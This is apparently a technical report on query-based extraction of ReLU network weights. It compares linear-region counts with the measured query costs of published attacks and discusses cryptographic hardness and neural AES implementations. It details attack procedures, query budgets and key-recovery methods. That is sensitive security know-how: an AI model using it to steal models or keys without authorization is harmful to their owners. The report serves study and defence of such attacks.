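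An approximate count is often enough to compare two networks. In *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks*, Serra and Ramalingam (2018) pick a few neurons at random and require the number of active ones to be odd, or to be even. This rules out about half of all activation combinations. They keep adding such constraints until no combination the network can produce is left. If some combination usually remains after r constraints, the network probably has more than about 2ʳ regions. Their method gave lower bounds that hold with 95% probability, and it was orders of magnitude faster than exact counting on networks with many regions.

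### Sampling lines

The practical method for larger networks is to draw lines through the input space, count the regions along each line exactly, and average the counts. *Expressivity Saturation* (2026) does this for networks of 160 to 384 neurons and reports both the number of regions per neuron and the share of the theoretical maximum. These two measures can rank the same networks differently. The third column below gives the upper limit for a line, and the last column assumes that the figure Hanin and Rolnick measured on MNIST, about one region per neuron, also applies here.

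| Layers | Neurons | Most regions possible on a line | Typical number on a line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 32 | 160 | 39,135,393 | about 160 |
| 3 of 64 | 192 | 274,625 | about 192 |
| 3 of 128 | 384 | 2,146,689 | about 384 |

Judged by the maximum, the network with the fewest neurons comes first. Judged by the typical number, it comes last.

An average over lines also doesn't estimate the total region count. The hyperplanes of 20 first-layer neurons on two inputs form 211 regions if they are in general position and 21 if they are all parallel, but a randomly chosen infinite line crosses all 20 in both cases. In a network with one hidden layer, sampling infinite lines therefore only recovers the number of hyperplanes. In typical deep networks, the average is close to the number of neurons, because most neurons' boundaries bend too gently to cross a line many times. The sawtooth is the exception,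 since its input space is itself a line, with over a million crossings.

### Which inputs, and which regions

Restricting the inputs can shrink the count. In the small example, the network of A, B, C and D has 12 regions over all inputs but two when both inputs are between 0.1 and 0.9, because only C's line crosses that square. Multiplying all the biases by ten would move C's line out of the square and leave one region. Hanin and Rolnick proved that scaling every bias by the same positive factor only stretches or shrinks the whole pattern, so the count over all inputs would still be 12.

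Published counts cover different ranges of inputs. Serra and colleagues count inside the box from 0 to 1, *Towards an Expressivity-Normalized Energy-Demand Comparison of ANNs, RNNs, and SNNs* counts inside a box from −10 to 10, and the general-position formula covers all real inputs. The box also affects the hyperplane count. Serra and Ramalingam use a solver to find the largest and smallest total each neuron can reach within the box. If both have the same sign, the neuron never switches within the box and has no critical hyperplane there.

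Realistic data is a far smaller set than any box. The 60,000 training images of MNIST can occupy at most 60,000 of the 4.29 billion regions of the 32-neuron layer, or about 0.0014%. Even so, real images seem to lie about as close to a region border, where critical points are found, as random points do. Hanin and Rolnick measured the distance from 10,000 random points, scaled to resemble MNIST, to the nearest border. The average was between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N for a network of N neurons, and points taken from the training or test images gave similar results. The right set of inputs for judging extraction depends on which queries the service accepts.

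The remaining disagreement is over what to treat as one region. Stargalla and colleagues found six definitions in the literature, and illustrate them with a network that has two inputs, x and y, and six hidden neurons. Its output is always 0, −x or −y. The neurons show seven on/off combinations, so counting every combination gives seven regions. Two of these occur only along lines with no area, and leaving them out gives five. The output equals −y on three of the five, which touch each other, and merging them brings the total down to three. The merged region is everything below a line that follows the negative x-axis and turns upwards at the origin, so it has a dent at the turn. If every region must be convex (without dents), it has to be cut in two, which makes four. This report ends a region wherever a neuron switches, so it counts five.

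The choice usually makes little difference, but it matters in narrow networks, where a whole layer is often inactive, and in networks that someone has padded on purpose. The pair of cancelling neurons described earlier raised the region count of A, B and C from 7 to 11. Merging brings the count back to 7, and an attacker could detect only those seven regions from the outputs.

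## What theory says about cost as the count grows

In theory, the number of queries the differential attack needs grows only a little faster than the number of neurons and does not depend on the total number of linear regions. The attack can still run out of arithmetic precision when hyperplanes lie extremely close together, and some networks cannot be extracted by any efficient attack because of the function they compute.

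### How many critical points an attacker needs

Suppose a network has N neurons, and each critical point the attacker finds is equally likely to belong to any of them. (In real networks the chances are less even.) Once the attacker has found points from k different neurons, the next point belongs to a new neuron with probability (N − k)/N, so the next new neuron takes N/(N − k) points on average. Adding up these waits gives

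N × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N) ≈ N ln N + 0.58N.

This is the coupon collector's problem. Finding all 256 neurons takes 1,568 points on average. The search slows down towards the end, with the first 128 neurons taking about 177 points and the last one taking 256.

If the attacker wants two points per neuron, to look for matching results, the average number of points needed for 256 neurons rises to about 2,140. Deeper networks require more points. In a network with eight layers of 256 neurons, only one point in eight belongs to the first layer, so the attacker needs about 12,500 points to see every first-layer neuron once. The attacker can keep the other points for later layers.

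Each critical point also takes queries to locate and measure. Carlini and colleagues estimate that a simple binary search takes about one query per bit of precision, so locating a point to 50 bits takes about 50 queries. Measuring the bend in all d input directions with the three-query formula takes 2d + 1 queries, because every direction shares the query at the critical point. The diagonal steps that compare the signs of the weights take another 2(d − 1). For a network with 784 inputs, measuring one point therefore takes 3,135 queries.

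In a network with one hidden layer, the attacker can calculate whether a new point lies on a hyperplane they have already recovered, so they need to measure each neuron only once. Each repeat adds only the work of searching for the point. The table applies these figures to two such networks with 784 inputs.

| | 256 neurons | 512 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Points needed to see every neuron | 1,568 | 3,490 |
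| Queries to find them | about 78,000 | about 175,000 |
| Queries to measure one point per neuron | about 803,000 | about 1,605,000 |
| Total queries | about 881,000 | about 1,780,000 |
| Linear regions | 2²⁵⁶ | 2⁵¹² |

Doubling the number of neurons roughly doubles the attacker's work, but it squares the number of regions.

### Why the region count drops out

Each neuron's hyperplane borders many regions but has only one set of weights. In the layer of 32 neurons on MNIST images, the other 31 hyperplanes cut each neuron's hyperplane into 2³¹ pieces, and each piece separates two regions. The bend at any of these two billion pieces gives the same ratios between the weights, so the attacker needs to measure it at only one. A 33rd neuron would double the number of regions but require only one more set of measurements, which is a little over 3,000 queries.

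The pieces of a deeper neuron's hyperplane have different tilts, but all the tilts follow from the same weights, combined with earlier layers that the attacker already knows. The attacker therefore doesn't need to measure every piece, only enough points for each neuron in the previous layer to be active at least once. If that layer has 256 neurons and each is active at half of the points, independently of the others, about nine points are enough on average. The number of points needed grows with the logarithm of the layer's width and doesn't depend on the number of pieces.

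The number of regions along a line can matter, though. Rolnick and Körding expect the queries for the first layer to grow in proportion to

(number of inputs) × (total number of neurons) × log(neurons in the first layer).

They reason that the number of lines the attacker needs to hit every first-layer hyperplane is proportional to the last factor. The number of critical points each line yields is proportional to the second factor, and the number of queries each critical point takes is proportional to the first.

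The second factor is the number of crossings on a line, which is close to the number of neurons in typical networks but far larger in the sawtooth. Only one of the roughly one million bends in the 20-layer sawtooth comes from the first layer, so an attacker who picked bends at random would need about a million attempts to find it.

### When hyperplanes lie too close together

The best theoretical argument for counting critical points is that attackers need more precision as hyperplanes become denser. To measure a neuron's bend, an attacker needs a neighbourhood in which no other neuron switches, and higher density makes these neighbourhoods smaller.

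For a network with one hidden layer, Carlini and colleagues give a condition that guarantees isolation. Suppose that at the critical point every other neuron's total is more than δ away from zero. Then no other neuron switches as long as the attacker's step ε satisfies

ε < δ / (sum of the absolute values of all first-layer weights).

In the small network of A, B and C, the weights add up to 1 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 5. At C's critical point (0.5, 1), the totals of A and B are 0.5 and 1, so any step below 0.5/5 = 0.1 is safe. At (0.01, 1.98), also on C's line, A's total is only 0.01, so only steps below 0.01/5 = 0.002 are guaranteed to be safe. The condition is cautious, since A would not switch until the attacker had moved 0.01.

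Adding neurons tightens the condition because, with N neurons of similar size, the sum of the weights grows in proportion to N and the smallest of the other totals tends to shrink in proportion to 1/N. The guaranteed step therefore shrinks roughly as 1/N², so the attacker needs about two more bits of precision each time N doubles.

*An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network* (Daniely and Granot, 2021) describes a search for a bend on a line whose bends are at least δ apart. In exact arithmetic, the search halves the interval about log₂(2/δ²) times, so making δ half as large adds only two halvings. For example, the search takes 42 halvings if δ is one millionth and 44 if δ is half of that.

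Real computers have limited precision. A 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant bits, so neighbouring numbers between ½ and 1 are 2⁻⁵³ apart. The sawtooth network with k layers has pieces 2⁻ᵏ wide, and the attacker has to keep each step within a piece, so a network with enough layers could exhaust this precision.

With 32 layers, half a piece is 2⁻³³ wide and contains 2²⁰ 64-bit inputs. The attacker can therefore set the length of a step to about twenty bits of precision, which is what Carlini and colleagues got for first-layer weights before refining them. Each additional layer removes one bit. With 53 layers, the pieces are as narrow as the gaps between neighbouring 64-bit numbers, and every input the attacker can submit between ½ and 1 falls on the end of a piece. With 54 layers, the network returns 0 for all of these inputs.

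On this rough calculation, the attack would start to become difficult at around 30 layers and could measure nothing in this range at 53. It could handle somewhat more layers with inputs closer to zero, where floating-point numbers are denser. These figures come from arithmetic, not from an attempt to extract a sawtooth. At 54 layers, the bends have also disappeared from the function the computer evaluates, so there would be little left to protect.

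The spacing of the hyperplanes matters here, and the region count doesn't measure it. The 32-layer sawtooth has 2³² regions between 0 and 1, and so does the single layer of 32 neurons on MNIST images. But a line through the MNIST network's input space crosses at most 32 hyperplanes, and the sawtooth has over four billion bends in an interval of length one.

In ordinary networks, a typical point is much farther from the nearest border. If the distances that Hanin and Rolnick measured carry over to a network of 2,048 neurons, that distance is between 0.0002 and 0.0007, more than a trillion times the gap between neighbouring 64-bit numbers.

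An attacker can also avoid crowded areas, because they need only a few well-isolated points on each hyperplane. Rolnick and Körding sampled lines far from the origin because boundaries lie closer together near it. This strategy doesn't help against the sawtooth, whose bends all lie between 0 and 1, or against two nearly identical hyperplanes, which stay close together over long distances.

### What the guarantees assume

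Daniely and Granot proved that an attacker can recover a network with one hidden layer of any width. With d inputs and d₁ neurons, their algorithm needs a number of queries proportional to at most

d₁·log(1/δ) + d₁·d.

The first term covers the search for one critical point per neuron, and the second covers the measurements. The formula has no extra logarithm from the coupon collector's problem because, in a network with one hidden layer, a single line crosses every hyperplane that isn't parallel to it exactly once. An attacker who follows the line from one critical point to the next therefore never finds the same neuron twice.

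The algorithm also avoids searching through the eight sign combinations. Because ReLU(t) and ReLU(−t) differ by t, an attacker who picks the wrong side for neuron C, for example, can correct the error by adding a multiple of 2x₁ + x₂ − 2 to the output. The copy has a slightly different form from the original but produces the same outputs.

The guarantee requires the hyperplanes to be in general position, and δ measures how far they are from violating this condition. Daniely and Granot argue that the requirement is mild. If a random number between −2⁻ᵈ and 2⁻ᵈ is added to each weight, then with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ᵈ, δ is large enough for the algorithm to run in polynomial time. For 784 inputs, this change is far too small to affect the network's use.

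For two hidden layers, they proved a similar result under two further conditions. The first layer must have no more neurons than there are inputs, and a small change in any first-layer neuron's output must always change the network's output, so that first-layer hyperplanes can always be detected. The second condition holds for most choices of weights if the second layer has at least 3.5 times as many neurons as the first. Extra hyperplanes in the second layer therefore help the attacker, because they make it less likely that a first-layer neuron can switch on or off without affecting the output.

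Rolnick and Körding proved that, for almost all networks of any depth that meet two conditions, the borders between regions determine the architecture and the hidden layers' weights and biases, up to reordering and rescaling. Switching any neuron on or off must change the network's linear function, and the hyperplanes of any two connected neurons must intersect. The attacker follows a deeper neuron's hyperplane to where it crosses an earlier neuron's, and how much it bends there gives the weight between the two.

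Each crossing can supply one weight, so with a favourable arrangement the number of queries for the deeper layers can grow in proportion to the number of weights. But Rolnick and Körding don't give a general bound for these layers, because the number of queries depends on how hard it is to travel from one crossing to the next. They also mention neurons whose critical points form a closed surface around a limited part of the input space. These neurons are harder to find than ones whose hyperplanes extend to infinity, because random lines may miss them.

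### When the outputs don't determine the weights

If the hyperplanes of two connected neurons never meet, there may be no way to determine the weight between them. Suppose a first layer contains two neurons with totals x₁ and −x₁, and a second-layer neuron E has the total

ReLU(−x₁) − w·ReLU(x₁) − 1,

where w is zero or positive. When x₁ is positive, E's total is −w·x₁ − 1, which is negative for every permitted w, so E outputs zero. When x₁ is negative, the term with w vanishes. The network therefore gives the same answers whether w is 0, 5 or 1,000. E's critical points all lie at x₁ = −1, whereas the first-layer neurons switch at x₁ = 0, so the hyperplanes never meet.

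*Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) studies hidden symmetries, in which different weights give the same function for reasons other than reordering and rescaling neurons. In experiments with random networks, these symmetries became more common as depth increased and less common as width and the number of inputs increased. Adding neurons can therefore make the weights harder to determine if the neurons form new layers, and easier if they widen existing ones.

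Researchers are still studying exactly when a function determines its network. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) credits Ramakrishnan with an example showing that two standard conditions, close to those of Rolnick and Körding, are not enough by themselves.

Hidden symmetries don't protect a network against functionally equivalent extraction. An attacker who can't determine w can set it to zero and still have a perfect copy. Carlini and colleagues may have seen something similar. Some of their copies agreed with the original to within 2⁻⁴⁵ on almost all inputs, but they could not match the copies' weights to the original's. They suspected that the networks had symmetries beyond reordering and rescaling.

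### Networks that are hard for cryptographic reasons

Some networks resist every efficient query attack, if standard assumptions in cryptography hold. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022) proved this with pseudorandom functions in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*. A pseudorandom function takes a secret key and a string of bits and returns a bit. Without the key, no efficient program can tell the function's outputs from coin flips, even if the program chooses the inputs.

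A ReLU network can compute such a function, but an attacker could submit inputs other than 0 and 1, which the function's designers never considered. Chen and colleagues add layers to handle these inputs. One part of the network rounds each real input to 0 or 1 according to its sign. Because a ReLU network's output can't jump from 0 to 1, this part gives intermediate values when an input is close to zero. A second part detects such inputs and produces a large number. The network subtracts this number from the result before a final ReLU, so the output is zero wherever the rounding fails.

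An attacker gains nothing by submitting real numbers to this network. For any real input, anyone who knows the pseudorandom function's value at the rounded bits can calculate the network's output without the key. An efficient attack on the network would therefore also break the pseudorandom function.

In the construction, the neurons that compute the pseudorandom function can switch only when the rounded inputs change. The final ReLU outputs zero wherever that happens, so the network's output never bends at the critical points on those neurons' hyperplanes. This violates Rolnick and Körding's condition that every switch must change the network's linear function, so the two results don't conflict.

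Chen and colleagues' construction adds two hidden layers to those that compute the pseudorandom function. Under the decisional Diffie-Hellman assumption, which underlies some public-key encryption, six hidden layers are enough to prevent an attacker from learning even an approximate copy with a small constant error. The number of neurons needs to grow only polynomially with the number of inputs, and Daniely and Granot's algorithm could extract a typical one-layer network with that many neurons. The difficulty comes from the pseudorandom function and the way the network hides its bends.

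An attacker who can choose the inputs has a large advantage. Chen and colleagues proved, under a related assumption, that networks with two hidden layers are already hard to learn for an attacker who sees only the outputs for random inputs. Daniely and Granot showed that an attacker who chooses the inputs can recover many networks of that depth. Both hardness results are for the worst case, so they show that hard networks exist but give no evidence that training on images or text would produce one.

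### Ciphers built from ReLUs

A network can also compute a very complicated function and still be easy to attack. In *Deep Neural Cryptography*, Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues (2026) built ReLU networks that compute block ciphers, including the widely used AES-128. No known practical attack recovers an AES-128 key from binary messages and their encryptions. But by submitting real numbers to the most natural ReLU version, Gerault and colleagues recovered the key in time proportional to its length, with a 100% success rate.

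Shamir, in *Deep Neural Cryptography*, the slides of a talk on the same work, gives a simple example of why real numbers help. The function

ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1)

equals 1 for the bits 101 and 0 for the other seven combinations. With n bits, an attacker restricted to binary inputs has to try on the order of 2ⁿ combinations to find the special one. An attacker who can submit real numbers needs only n queries. They start from the point where every input is 0.5 and add n to one input at a time. In this example, (3.5, 0.5, 0.5) gives 2.5, so the first bit is 1. The point (0.5, 3.5, 0.5) gives 0, so the second bit is 0.

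AES begins by combining each message bit x with a key bit k by exclusive or (XOR), which gives 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they agree. One natural ReLU version is

ReLU(x − k) + ReLU(k − x).

This function has a bend at x = k, so the position of the bend reveals the key bit. The attacker sets x slightly above 0 and then slightly below. The two results are the same if k is 0 and differ if k is 1, and any difference usually carries through to the output.

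AES processes its data in bytes and repeatedly replaces each byte using a fixed table called the S-box. AES-128 uses the S-box 160 times on the data, and each use takes 1,024 neurons in Shamir's design, so these lookups alone take 163,840 neurons. The attacker can ignore nearly all of the network's neurons. The cipher's design is public, so the 128 key bits are the only secret, and each one shows up in a bend at the start of the network.

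The attack still works when every input is limited to the range from 0 to 1. The limit prevents the attacker from comparing results just above and below 0, but the attacker can use the S-box instead. When the S-box outputs 00000000, small changes to its input have no effect. Any other output changes, and the change usually spreads to the final result. Only the input byte 01010010 produces 00000000, so the attacker tries different message bytes until small changes have no effect, then XORs that message byte with 01010010 to get the key byte. This takes at most 256 tries for each of 16 bytes, or 4,096 in total.

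Some published results on longer keys disagree. *Assessing Geometric Security of AES Neural Realizations* (Kim, 2026) reports linear-time recovery of the full key for AES-128, AES-192 and AES-256. *Cryptanalysis of Deep Neural Cryptography* (Kim and Lee, 2026) says that the known attacks recover only the first round key, which is the whole key in AES-128 but half of it in AES-256. Its attack recovers the other half in about 2³⁹ queries.

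Gerault and colleagues also found a way to protect these networks, using a construction similar to that of Chen and colleagues. The protected network rounds any input below 0.33 to 0 and any input above 0.66 to 1, and sets the whole output to zero if any input lies in between. They proved that real-valued queries then reveal no more about the key than binary queries do. On the input side, Shamir's version of these filters needs six ReLUs per bit, or 768 for a 128-bit message, which is less than 0.5% of the number of neurons in the S-boxes. Adding the filters makes a network that an attacker could break in linear time as secure as AES.

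The proof assumes exact real numbers. Kim and Lee found an input value that the protected network fails to round to 0 or 1 in floating-point arithmetic. They used it to recover the first round key of AES-128 in 128 queries. The attack worked in two 16-bit formats as well as in 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, so higher precision doesn't remove the weakness. Forcing every input into the range from 0 to 1 before the rounding step blocks this attack, but nobody has proved that the whole construction is secure in finite precision.

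## Extraction experiments compared with the count

Carlini and colleagues reported how many queries their 2020 attack needed on six networks of different sizes. If more hyperplanes or regions make extraction harder, the networks with higher counts should have needed more queries. Networks are usually described by their layer widths, so a 784-32-1 network has 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 32 neurons and one output.

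### Six networks under one attack

| Network | Hidden neurons | Regions (at least) | Queries | Queries per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-10-10-1 | 20 | 2¹⁰ | 2¹⁶·⁰ (66,000) | 3,300 |
| 10-20-20-1 | 40 | 2¹⁹·² | 2¹⁷·¹ (140,000) | 3,500 |
| 40-20-10-10-1 | 40 | 2²⁰ | 2¹⁷·⁸ (228,000) | 5,700 |
| 80-40-20-1 | 60 | 2⁴⁰ | 2¹⁸·⁵ (371,000) | 6,200 |
| 784-32-1 | 32 | 2³² | 2¹⁹·² (602,000) | 18,800 |
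| 784-128-1 | 128 | 2¹²⁸ | 2²¹·⁵ (2,970,000) | 23,200 |

The region counts here come from applying the general-position formula to the first layer alone, as Carlini and colleagues did not count regions. Deeper neurons can only divide those regions further, so the networks with several hidden layers have at least this many.

The last two networks are the easiest to compare because they differ only in the width of the hidden layer. Going from 32 to 128 neurons multiplies the hyperplane count by 4, the region count by 2⁹⁶ (about 8 × 10²⁸) and the number of queries by 4.9. The coupon-collector estimate predicts that queries will grow by a factor of about 4.1 if the attacker measures each neuron once, and 5.4 if the attacker measures every critical point found, including repeats. An earlier attack by Jagielski and colleagues used 2¹⁸·² and 2²⁰·² queries on the same two networks, an increase by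 a factor of 4.

Neither the number of regions nor the number of neurons predicts which network takes more queries to extract when the networks have different numbers of inputs. The 80-40-20-1 network has at least 256 times as many regions as 784-32-1 and nearly twice as many neurons, yet the attack took 38% fewer queries on it. The 10-20-20-1 network also has more neurons than 784-32-1, but took less than a quarter of the queries.

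Most of the difference probably comes from the number of inputs, because measuring a critical point takes thousands of queries with 784 inputs and only a few dozen with ten. Ranking the networks by neurons multiplied by inputs (200, 400, 1,600, 4,800, 25,088 and 100,352) gives the same order as ranking them by query count, and so does ranking them by number of weights.

Neither figure is proportional to the number of queries. From the first row to the last, neurons times inputs grows about 500-fold, while the queries grow 45-fold. With ten inputs, the three-query formula measures a critical point in 39 queries, but the attack used over 3,000 per neuron. It used the rest for other steps, such as locating critical points, measuring points that turned out to belong to other layers, and following bent hyperplanes.

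By the minimum figures, the region count puts only one of the fifteen pairs of networks in the wrong order, while the hyperplane count puts three in the wrong order and ties on another. This may overstate how well the region count does, because the minimum ignores the deeper layers, and a higher total could put 40-20-10-10-1 out of order as well. Either way, the size of the region count doesn't predict the number of queries, since extracting a network with 2⁹⁶ times as many regions as another took only five times as many queries. Taking the logarithm would fix the scale, but for a single layer with enough inputs, the base-2 logarithm of the region count is just the number of neurons.

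Six networks are too few to support many firm conclusions. The two with 784 inputs are also the only two with a single hidden layer, so the effect of the number of inputs is hard to separate from that of depth. Each network also has only one query figure, so the data don't show how much the number of queries varies from run to run. Foerster and colleagues found that some improvements reported in this field came from unfair comparisons, for instance between networks trained on random data and on standard benchmarks, or between networks of different depths.

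A proper test would involve attacking many networks that differ in one respect at a time, counting the regions of each, and fitting the difficulty of extraction to that count. None of the experiments discussed here does this.

### Three deeper networks

Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Deep*, come closer to isolating the effect of the inputs. They attacked three networks with eight hidden layers each. Two classify MNIST digits, and the third classifies CIFAR-10 images, which are small colour photographs with 3,072 values each. The notation 8⁽⁸⁾ means eight layers of eight neurons. The figures cover signature recovery on a desktop processor. They attacked each layer separately, assuming the attacker already knew the earlier ones.

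| Network | Hidden neurons | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784-8⁽⁸⁾-1 | 64 | 2²⁷·⁶⁴ | 2 h 6 min |
| 784-16⁽⁸⁾-1 | 128 | 2²⁸·⁴⁸ | 11 h 17 min |
| 3072-8⁽⁸⁾-10 | 64 | 2²⁹·⁷² | 27 h 38 min |

The CIFAR-10 network has half as many neurons as the wider MNIST network but took 2.4 times as many queries to extract. It has the same number of neurons as the narrower MNIST network but 3.9 times as many inputs, and it took 4.2 times as many queries.

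The region count can't explain that last increase. Everything after the first layer depends on the input only through the totals of the eight first-layer neurons, so once a network has eight inputs, adding more can't raise the maximum number of regions. The CIFAR-10 network's 2,288 extra inputs therefore don't raise its maximum, although the two networks may well have different numbers of regions after training.

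These figures are also limited because Liu and colleagues decided in advance to use 500 critical points for the first layer and 3,000 for each later one. The totals therefore mainly reflect the number of queries per point, and are weak evidence of how many points each network requires. On the second layer, each point took about 6,500 queries with 784 inputs and 24,800 with 3,072, or roughly eight queries per input in both cases.

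Width had more effect on time than on queries. Doubling the number of neurons in each layer multiplied the number of queries by 1.8 and the time by 5.4.

### One network, different attacks

The number of queries can depend more on the attack than on the network. Rolnick and Körding's method used 2²² queries on 10-10-10-1, 64 times as many as the 2020 attack used on the same network. The 2020 attack used only 45 times as many queries on the largest of the six networks as on the smallest. On 10-20-20-1, Rolnick and Körding's method used 2²⁵ queries and failed to recover the network in ten attempts.

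The number of queries needed also depends on how exact the copy has to be. Jagielski and colleagues needed half as many queries as Carlini and colleagues to extract the 784-32-1 network. But the bound on their copy's worst-case output error was about 23, compared with about six billionths for Carlini and colleagues' copy.

With the methods of 2020, each extra neuron in a wide layer doubled the time needed to find the neurons' signs. Canales-Martínez and colleagues avoided this doubling by taking votes from 200 critical points per neuron. They used separate methods for the first and last hidden layers.

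Foerster and colleagues found that testing more critical points often doesn't correct wrong signs, despite earlier expectations that it would. The share of points that agreed on a sign usually settled after about ten votes, and in many networks the number of correct signs stopped rising after 25. The difficult neurons had weights similar to those of other neurons in the same layer. An input change meant for one such neuron also affects the similar neurons, and their combined effect can mask the one the attacker is looking for.

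They tested this explanation by altering two difficult neurons in a 784-32⁽⁸⁾-1 network. The vote gave the right sign with high confidence when they moved a neuron's weights away from its neighbours', and the wrong sign, also with high confidence, when they moved the weights closer. The number of hyperplanes stayed the same, so the difficulty came from how similar the neurons were.

Foerster and colleagues then cut the number of votes to 15 and left the difficult neurons until later in the attack, which made sign recovery up to 14.8 times faster. The whole attack sped up much less because signature recovery takes most of the time. On an MNIST network with two hidden layers and 16,721 parameters, the total time fell from at least 150 minutes to 98.

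Liu and colleagues combined voting with another method from Canales-Martínez and colleagues, which solves a system of linear equations to find all the signs in a layer at once. Beyond the first layer or so, this method usually has too few equations. Liu and colleagues filled the gap with the voting method's most confident signs and with more equations from nearby linear regions. On 784-8⁽⁸⁾-1, voting alone got every sign right in only two of the seven layers after the first, while the combination did so in all seven. On the 3072-256⁽⁸⁾-10 network that Canales-Martínez and colleagues had attacked, voting alone made 15 errors and the combination made none. Both tests assumed that the attacker had already recovered the earlier layers correctly.

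### From three layers to eight

Before Liu and colleagues' work, attacks on networks of similar width could barely get past the third hidden layer. On the fourth layer of a 784-16⁽⁸⁾-1 network, Foerster and colleagues' version recovered 6 of the 16 neurons after 36 hours. Liu and colleagues found two mistakes in the method that become more serious with depth.

An attacker sometimes has too few equations to recover a neuron in a deeper layer. The attacker moves the input in many directions and solves for the neuron's weights on the active neurons of the previous layer. If three neurons are active in the second layer but only two in the first, every change that reaches the second layer is a combination of the same two changes. The attacker then has only two independent equations for three unknown weights, so the 2020 method can return the wrong weights. On the fourth layer of 784-8⁽⁸⁾-1, only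 about 6% of the critical points gave a unique solution.

Liu and colleagues keep all the solutions for each point and look for one that two points share. Suppose a neuron has four unknown weights, and each point narrows them down to a plane through the origin. Two planes from the same neuron share a line, which gives the neuron's signature (its weights up to a multiplier). In four dimensions, two unrelated planes almost always meet only at the origin, so a shared line is also good evidence that both points belong to the same neuron. This method made at least 90% of the target layer's critical points usable.

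The shortage of equations comes from a bottleneck, an earlier layer with fewer active neurons than the layer before the target. The shortage can therefore affect a network with few hyperplanes, and adding neurons at the bottleneck could reduce it.

The 2020 attack assigned critical points to the layer under attack if several of them gave matching results. But two critical points of a deeper neuron also match if all the neurons in between, from the target layer onwards, are in the same state at both points. In narrow networks this happens often enough to mislead the attacker.

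To filter out these points, Liu and colleagues calculate about 100 places where a point's hyperplane should cross the hyperplanes of neurons they have already recovered. They then query the network to check whether it bends there. If any crossing is missing, the hyperplane must have turned at a neuron they haven't recovered yet, so the point belongs to a deeper layer. The test misses some of these points, so they also discard unusually small groups of matching points and groups that match many points already known to be deeper.

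Wider networks have less of this problem. Their neurons cut the input space into smaller regions, so two critical points are less likely to have all the neurons in between in the same states. Liu and colleagues collected 100,000 critical points while attacking the fourth layer of a network with sixteen layers of 256 neurons. These formed 189 groups of more than two points, and only three groups came from the wrong layer. More linear regions thus made this step easier for the attacker. But the extra width slowed another step, because comparing the solutions of different points takes much longer when each solution has more weights.

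With these corrections, Liu and colleagues recovered 99.6% of the weights that matter in the fourth layer of 784-16⁽⁸⁾-1 in about 40 minutes. But on the second layer, which Foerster and colleagues could already recover, the improved attack used about 40 times as many queries as theirs.

To run the whole attack, Liu and colleagues also had to limit the errors that carry over from layer to layer. One remedy was to rescale the equations so that all their entries lie between −1 and 1, which made the partial weights in the third layer of 784-8⁽⁸⁾-1 about ten times more precise.

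They then extracted both networks with layers of eight neurons from start to finish. For 784-8⁽⁸⁾-1, this took about an hour and 47 minutes, including only four minutes to find the signs. On 75% of inputs, the copy's output was within 0.003% of the original's.

The attack on 784-16⁽⁸⁾-1 stopped at the seventh layer, where it recovered only 12 of the 16 signatures, all at low precision. Here the network with more hyperplanes was harder to extract. Liu and colleagues name rounding errors as the main limitation of the full attack, but one failure at one width doesn't show how strongly these errors depend on the number of neurons.

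**Weights that more queries did not recover.** Even when they assumed perfect knowledge of the earlier layers, Liu and colleagues missed some weights that affect the output. In 784-16⁽⁸⁾-1, doubling the critical points per layer from 3,000 to 6,000 reduced the number of missed weights from 25 to 7. In 784-8⁽⁸⁾-1, however, eight weights were missed with either number of critical points.

Each of these eight weights connects two neurons that are both active on some inputs, but the earlier neuron is inactive at every critical point of the later one. The attacker learns about weights only at critical points, so this method never reveals these eight. The problem is caused by the arrangement of the hyperplanes and occurred in the network with fewer neurons.

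### Sorting critical points before measuring them

In the attacks described so far, the attacker measures a critical point before finding out which layer it belongs to, so every deeper hyperplane adds to the work of extracting the first layer. In *Geometric Critical Point Screening*, Duan and Tang (2026) avoid most of this extra work by searching along three parallel lines in the same plane.

The small example network shows why three lines help. Neuron C's hyperplane crosses the lines x₂ = −1, x₂ = 0 and x₂ = 1 at x₁ = 1.5, 1 and 0.5. These points are evenly spaced because the hyperplane is straight. Neuron D, in the second layer, has critical points on the same lines at x₁ = 3, 3 and 2. These are unevenly spaced, so its hyperplane must bend between them. The attacker can see this without measuring any weights. A deeper neuron can still pass this test if its hyperplane doesn't bend between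 the lines, so the attacker has to measure a few unwanted points.

The method also works on the second layer if the network has more inputs than first-layer neurons. The attacker then searches a part of the input space where every first-layer neuron is active. No first-layer neuron switches there, so the second layer's hyperplanes are straight too.

For a network with N total neurons, d₀ inputs and d₁ first-layer neurons, Duan and Tang estimate that signature recovery takes on the order of N log N × d₀ queries with the old method and d₁ × d₀ with the new one, which does not depend on N. In 784-8⁽⁸⁾-1, N is 64 and d₁ is 8, so by these formulas the new method needs about 3% as many queries as the old one, using natural logarithms. In their experiment on this network, the figure for the first layer was 3.2%. The agreement may be partly luck, because the formulas leave out constant factors.

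The time fell to 1.7% of the earlier method's on the first layer and 3.7% on the second. The number of queries on the second layer fell to 0.1%, which is a drop from about 19 million to about 19,000 if the comparison is with Liu and colleagues' figures. Part of the reduction in queries would come from the generous starting point, since 3,000 critical points is a lot for a layer of eight neurons. But the network was the same in both cases, so no count of its hyperplanes or regions could have predicted a thousandfold difference.

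### Using every output

The 2020 attack uses one output number at a time, but a digit classifier has ten, one for each digit. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (Abad, Carlet and colleagues, 2026) uses all ten to measure each critical point.

When neuron C switches in the example network, the output's gradient changes by (−6, −3). If the network had a second output, to which C contributed with a weight of 2 instead of −3, that output's gradient would change by (4, 2). Both changes have the same 2:1 ratio, because both come from C's weights and differ only in the multiplier. With ten outputs, a single critical point provides ten noisy measurements of the same ratios. Abad and colleagues combine them with a singular value decomposition, which finds the direction that best fits all ten.

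They tested this on networks with 784 inputs and one hidden layer of 8 or 32 neurons. With 64-bit arithmetic, their basic method took 1,570 queries per critical point, compared with 6,268 for their version of the 2020 measurement. The fourfold reduction comes from a simpler way of estimating the gradient on each side of the bend. It doesn't depend on the extra outputs, since a variant that read only one output also took 1,570 queries.

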